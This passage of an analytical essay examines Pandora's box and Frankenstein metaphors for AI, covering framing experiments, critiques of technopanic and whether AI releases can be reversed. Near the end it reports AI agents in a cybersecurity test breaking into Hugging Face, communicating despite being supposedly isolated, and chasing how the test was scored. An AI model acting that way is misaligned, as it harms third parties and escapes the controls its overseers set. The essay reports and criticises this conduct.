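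A larger experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), used the same national survey of 1,936 adults in which people had said what came to mind about AI. All participants read a short definition of AI. Some then read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements, and some read neither. The researchers also varied the pictures, showing virtual assistants (Alexa and Siri), friendly household robots, menacing film AIs (Skynet, a Terminator and Ultron) or no pictures. Participants then rated how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the scores for the question about a ban and averaged the three answers on a scale from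 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

| Text | Average support for AI (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both statements | 2.55 |
| Neither statement | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

The only reliable difference was between the social progress and Pandora's box frames, and it was small (Cohen's d = .17, about a sixth of a standard deviation). Neither frame differed reliably from no frame. Pictures had no effect by themselves but did have one in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the social progress statement appeared with pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the warning about the end of humanity appeared with pictures of Skynet and Ultron. Even that group was, on average, slightly in favour of AI.

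Both studies found that a Pandora's box text by itself has little effect. Obozintsev had about 45 students in each group and was unlikely to detect an effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found, so these results do not conflict. The studies differ on the combination of frames, which raised positive emotions in the thesis but had no distinct effect on support in the national survey. The survey does not quite refute the thesis, because hope and support are different outcomes and one study used an article while the other used a sentence. Still, the thesis result is too weak a basis for a communications strategy.

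Later work has applied the Pandora's box label even more loosely. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the complaint that AI image generators steal artists' styles and livelihoods. That complaint involves a culprit and suggests an obvious remedy, payment, which neither the Pandora nor the Frankenstein story offers.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of wording. Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. In one version the systems "think" and "make decisions", while in the other the same sentences refer to patterns and mechanisms. A separate group read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risk, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Participants answered questions before and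 after reading, and the researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test, which left 815 people.

The human-like wording made little or no difference to views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control or whether AI is good for society. The openly alarming articles shifted views substantially, and their readers also began to describe AI in more human terms. The Frankenstein comparison treats an AI system as a being with aims of its own. Saying that software "thinks" does not seem to move readers very far toward that view, though it is a much milder suggestion than comparing software to a creature that murders its maker's family. The alarming articles also contained arguments, so their effect is not evidence that an image alone can change views.

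In the closest recent experiment on policy effects, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented AI's environmental impact to 2,142 Americans as either positive or negative. The positive version reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI-enabled technology. So a frame can change opinion about what governments should do, at least when it makes a specific claim. None of these experiments named Pandora or Frankenstein to readers and then asked what law they wanted.

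### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known test of a metaphor's effect on policy views was about crime, not AI. In this 2011 experiment, which Matthijs Maas cites, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky described crime as a beast or a virus. When asked what had influenced their answers, most participants pointed to the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions, and hardly any mentioned the metaphor.

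Later writers sometimes overstate the result. Cheng and colleagues write that the virus version caused people to prefer rehabilitation to punishment, but it only reduced the majority who favored law and order.

Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, published in 2014, and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version of the text without a metaphor, which the original study lacked, and in two experiments they asked for people's preferences both before and after reading. Readers moved towards tougher enforcement whichever version they read, so reading about crime seemed to matter more than what the text compared it to. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the effect appeared again. The effect, if real, is modest and easily disappears when the experimental design changes.

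In their 2019 meta-analysis of experiments on metaphor in political messages, Britta Brugman and colleagues separated studies that change a metaphorical word, such as replacing "beast" with "virus," from studies that change the broader logic of a message. The AI experiments mostly changed the message and used no mythical image. Neither design captures well what a senator does by saying "Frankenstein" and then proposing a committee, because the name evokes a whole story and the proposal may not follow from it.

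Legislators also differ from the participants in these studies, who read one text, once, and answered immediately. A member of Congress hears about AI from staff, colleagues, companies and voters, and has a party position to consider. Participants were already paying attention to the text, and attention is probably what a politician most hopes to gain by mentioning a monster. Legislators also hear rival images, sometimes within the same month, as when Gallego and Vance drew opposite lessons from Frankenstein. The nearest equivalent in the experiments is the group that read both of the statements used by Bingaman and colleagues. Its support for AI was almost the same as that of people who had read neither.

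## Criticisms of the two images, and replies

The experiments do not settle whether Pandora's box and Frankenstein are good ways to think about AI. An image that persuades few voters can still mislead a committee that adopts it. Some critics want speakers to read the stories more carefully, and others want them to drop the stories.

### Misread stories

In *Love Your Monsters*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (2012) argues that people have forgotten what Victor Frankenstein did wrong. Latour thinks Victor's crime was that he "abandoned the creature to itself", not that he invented it. He relies on the creature's claim, made to Victor on an Alpine glacier, that it was good until misery made it a fiend.

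Latour was writing about environmentalists, not AI. He thought they wanted to renounce technology because of the damage it had done, like parents who give up halfway through raising a child. He wanted people to keep inventing and to look after what they invented. The precautionary principle allows governments to act on a danger before scientists are certain of it. He took it to mean that whoever starts something has to follow its unexpected consequences to the end, not that people should abstain from action.

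Commentators on AI have taken up this reading. Greenbaum and Gerstein (2025), in *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein’s fateful mistake?*, take Shelley's lesson to be "don't walk away from what you create". Patricca (2026) wrote "We are Victor now" in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, although the title's call to rein in the monster sounds more like control than care. Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (2025), a commentary on Guillermo del Toro's film of the novel, says the interesting question is what a maker owes the creature once its eyes are open.

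Greenbaum and Gerstein turn the reading into a policy modelled on drug regulation, in an article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted in full as *Fight AI's Frankenstein fate*. AI companies would document their training data, test systems intended for high-stakes uses before release, and monitor them afterwards. If error rates were high, regulators would order fixes and, if problems persisted, withdrawal. Their example is Vioxx, an arthritis drug prescribed to more than 80 million patients before the American regulator found that it doubled the risk of heart attacks.

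This is a reasonable plan, but it fits the two professors' moral badly. They write that "the fork in the road comes after creation, not before", yet their data rules apply while a company is making the system, and their tests come before anyone outside the company can use it. They also point out that most drugs fail in trials and never reach patients. A regulator that treated AI the same way would sometimes have to tell a company to keep its system in the laboratory, which is close to the popular moral the professors reject.

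The abandonment reading also depends on a maker who runs away, and AI companies mostly stay to update and sell what they have made. In *Love Your Scapegoats*, a reply to Latour, the Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton rewrites the plot to deal with this problem. In his version, the creator is Victor's chemistry professor, who is delighted with the creature, and Victor is a nervous assistant who flees. The professor resembles a company proud of its product, and Victor a researcher who resigns in alarm. Around the novel's 200th anniversary, an article in Scientific American suggested that OpenAI, which aimed to develop safer AI, was closer to what Latour had in mind. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform in 2026, so a maker's attention is evidently not enough.

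The novel also supports more than one reading. Victor warns Robert Walton, the explorer who rescues him in the Arctic, about the danger of seeking knowledge. Before he dies, Victor admits that he had a duty to make the creature happy, but says that his duty to his own species came first. Walton gives in to his frightened crew and turns his ship back, the one ambitious man in the book who stops in time. A writer in The New Atlantis complains that scientists and ethicists have ignored or even inverted the novel's moral teachings, but readers who accept this complaint can still disagree about what those teachings are.

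In the World Economic Forum's *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI* (2018), Adrienne Mayor dismisses the popular story of a curious girl with a forbidden jar as a modern fairy tale. She describes Pandora as an android built to Zeus's specifications, whose only mission is to enter a human home and unseal the jar. The character with a real choice is Epimetheus ("hindsight"), who is too charmed to heed his brother Prometheus ("foresight"). Mayor compares AI optimists such as Mark Zuckerberg to Epimetheus and worriers such as Stephen Hawking to Prometheus.

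Her version gives governments the useful task of inspecting the gift before accepting it. But it is not quite Hesiod's moral either, because in his poem nobody escapes what Zeus intends. It also does not help identify the Prometheus in a current dispute, since optimists and worriers both believe they are the ones looking ahead.

The best reply to Latour and Mayor is that a story can guide policy through its popular meaning, whatever its author intended. A senator who says "Frankenstein" to warn against reckless invention is making a claim about AI, and listeners understand it. Frampton (2026), in *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all*, credits Hesiod with a box, a curious Pandora and an order from Zeus never to open the box, none of which is in his poem. Yet Frampton urges readers to heed the warnings of AI's creators, which is much the same advice Mayor draws from the accurate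 version. The misreading does more harm when a speaker borrows the author's authority, because "Shelley warned us" is a claim about Shelley. Even then, a better reading of the novel cannot settle whether a developer should be liable for its system after release, because that depends on what such systems do.

### Technopanic and bad law

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blames the stories. In June 2023 he published an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", on the website of his firm, a16z. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

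Andreessen traces the fear of AI from Prometheus through Frankenstein to the Terminator films. He grants that such myths may have evolved to make people consider real risks, since fire can burn down a city. But he thinks this mythology ignores the far greater benefits of new technology and "inflames destructive emotion rather than reasoned analysis". He attacked the Prometheus myth again in a manifesto that October, and Hagy (2023) counted Frankenstein among the manifesto's targets.

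Andreessen bases his account of how fear becomes law on the history of Prohibition. Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and bootleggers supported the ban because they could profit from it. In AI, his Baptists are people who truly expect a catastrophe, while his bootleggers are researchers whose salaries depend on alarm and companies that want protection from competitors. He expects the bootleggers to get what they want even when the Baptists are right. Vance expresses a similar suspicion when he compares the companies' pleas for regulation to a Trojan horse.

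In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a paper for the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that frightening stories bring news outlets readers and help companies, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. An editor at the Guardian said that a feature on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as one on its best cases. Politicians, the paper argues, then regulate whichever harm is most prominent. It lists references to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror* among the signs of technopanic, and the same complaint would cover Frankenstein. The paper cites the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as examples of what fear can do to law.

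Andreessen accepts that a moral panic may begin with a legitimate concern. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics of AI are levelheaded. Their paper defines a technopanic as an intense response to a new technology and does not require the response to be excessive. By that definition, justified alarm is also a technopanic, so anyone who uses the word as a criticism still has to show that the danger is small.

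The age of a fear doesn't show whether it is justified. People have feared fire for as long as they have had it, and it is still dangerous. A record of past panics would be useful evidence only if it also included the warnings that proved right, such as public-health experts' objections to leaded petrol in the 1920s, decades before governments banned it.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues have a better historical example in the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life would end before the century did unless a single government controlled all the major weapons of war. No such government appeared, and humanity survived, so Russell was wrong about the remedy. But he may still have been right about the danger, and fear of nuclear war helped to produce binding treaties on testing and proliferation. Humanity's survival therefore does not show that the fear was useless.

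There is little evidence that panic has already produced bad AI law. According to the paper, there were nearly 600 AI bills in the American states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024, but that count doesn't show why legislators proposed them. Several of the paper's own examples involve ordinary worries. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy, and two senators wrote to Meta about spam, fraud and harassment. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues acknowledge that most governments had not acted on the extreme proposals. A short warning changed people's views very little in the experiments, so the old stories probably played a small part in these responses. This defends the images against the charge of doing harm, but only by implying that they have little influence.

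### Misplaced agency

Andreessen also thinks that Frankenstein misrepresents what AI is. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals," he wrote, and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. Critics much less fond of technology companies make a related complaint. In *Have we lost control over AI?*, the Spanish politician Alberto Garzón (2026) argues that the monster is a convenient story that distracts people from the doctor. He notes that AI companies have spent years announcing that their products might kill everyone while their share prices rose. He worries more about lost jobs and about a few private firms gaining control of other countries' infrastructure. His objection applies to the popular version of the novel, since Latour's version already treats the doctor as the main culprit.

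One scholarly critic would replace Frankenstein with another novel, Franz Kafka's *The Trial* (1925). In Shelley's book, the critic argues, the artificial being is separate from humans but thinks and feels much as they do. Its creation largely determines its relations with them, leaving the question of who will control whom. In Kafka's book, officials arrest Joseph K. on his thirtieth birthday and never tell him the charge. He spends a year trying to understand the court, which then executes him. He can neither avoid the court nor find anyone in charge of it, and it seems to respond to what he brings to it. When he invents a joiner named Lanz as an excuse to knock on doors, a woman tells him that Lanz is inside, and the room turns out to be the court.

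Generative AI resembles Kafka's court in some ways. Developers train it on human writing and then adjust it to suit users, which can make it more agreeable but less accurate. Users in turn change how they write to get better results. They can choose from endless text, but only among options the system has selected. This does not look like a fight with an outside enemy, and shutting down one rebellious machine would not fix it. A legislator who had Kafka in mind would probably care more about explanations and appeals for people whom an AI system has judged. The critic does grant that Shelley's creature has no inborn wish to dominate anyone.

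In *Strong and weak AI narratives*, Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) fear that stories about machines with human or superhuman minds draw attention away from bias, faked images and the use of artists' work without permission. They call these stories "strong" narratives, and call those about systems in use, such as chatbots and translation software, "weak" ones. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, gave a strong account of the chatbot LaMDA in 2022 when he called it sentient and asked colleagues to take care of it, as if it were a child.

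The three scholars find both kinds of narrative in official documents. A draft report from a European Parliament committee in 2021 suggested adding AI to the four classical elements. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much more practical, and its list of high-risk uses includes education, public services and border control. The scholars acknowledge that the final rules usually rest on weak narratives. Their evidence is therefore stronger for grand language in early policy documents than for neglected problems in the final rules.

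Their framework also assumes that all existing AI is narrow and that machines beyond human control belong to the future or to fiction. That assumption became hard to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that hundreds had joined the attack. Newsday later used the break-in to illustrate a reader's essay, *Are we asleep at the AI wheel?* (Richman, 2026), calling it an "alarming example of AI going rogue". Loss of control is now a problem with real systems, so a legislator can worry about it without neglecting the present. Andreessen's toaster comparison is also weaker than it was in 2023, because the agents pursued an objective and did damage without being alive.

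The details still fit Frankenstein poorly. There were many agents rather than one creature, and nobody had rejected them. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. They were more like Kafka's characters, because they were chasing something that people had set up for them.

On the question of agency, California holds the company responsible. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. This claim does not require the agents to have been passive tools. A court can likewise hold the owner of a private zoo liable if a tiger escapes and mauls a neighbour, even if the owner did not intend it. The Frankenstein comparison works best when the speaker includes both the creature, which does things nobody asked for, and the maker, who is answerable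 for them.

### What can be undone

People who compare AI to Pandora's box, or to a genie that will not go back into its bottle, often treat it as a single thing that somebody has already released. The Winnipeg Free Press editorial *Time for AI guardrails is right now* (2026) says that the genie is out and there is little chance of putting it back, while its headline calls for immediate guardrails. The two claims are compatible only if some decisions about AI can still be reversed, which depends heavily on how a company releases its models.

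A developer that has published a model's weights can delete the original files, but not the copies that others have downloaded. It also cannot make people install a safer version, and users with some skill can train the safeguards out of the version they have.

Unlike the contents of Pandora's box, a hosted model can be withdrawn after release. It stays on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can change the model overnight, refuse certain customers or switch it off. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

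A defender of the Pandora image could reply that withdrawing a model does not undo its effects. If a hosted model has helped someone write malicious software, the software still works after the model is withdrawn. Competitors also know what is possible and may build something similar. Once hospitals or banks depend on a model, switching it off can cause harm, so a technically easy withdrawal may become politically very difficult. This is a good reply, but it concerns particular consequences, which differ from one decision to another.

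| Decision | What the developer can take back | Fit with Pandora's box |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's weights | Nothing that others have already copied | Close |
| Publish a method for a dangerous attack | Nothing that others have already read | Close |
| Offer a hosted model | Access to it, but not what users have already done with it | Partial |
| Let agents act on outside systems | Their permissions, but not the damage they have done | Partial |
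| Train a model and keep it in-house | The model, unless somebody steals it or it gets out | Poor |

The image therefore best fits the publication of model weights and dangerous knowledge. Matthijs Maas doubts that society can patch its weaknesses as easily as programmers patch software. His doubt matters most in these cases, because defenders cannot gain time by recalling what has been released. The image fits much less well when a government is deciding how to supervise a hosted model, where the claim that it is too late to act is usually an excuse.

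Even for published weights, the image of Pandora's box omits the benefits. Everything that leaves her jar is an evil, but a published model also helps researchers, small companies and people who do not want to depend on a distant supplier. Regulators worry that publication is permanent, but that permanence protects these users, because no company or government can take away their copies. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June. A developer unsure how the harms and benefits compare can offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has published.
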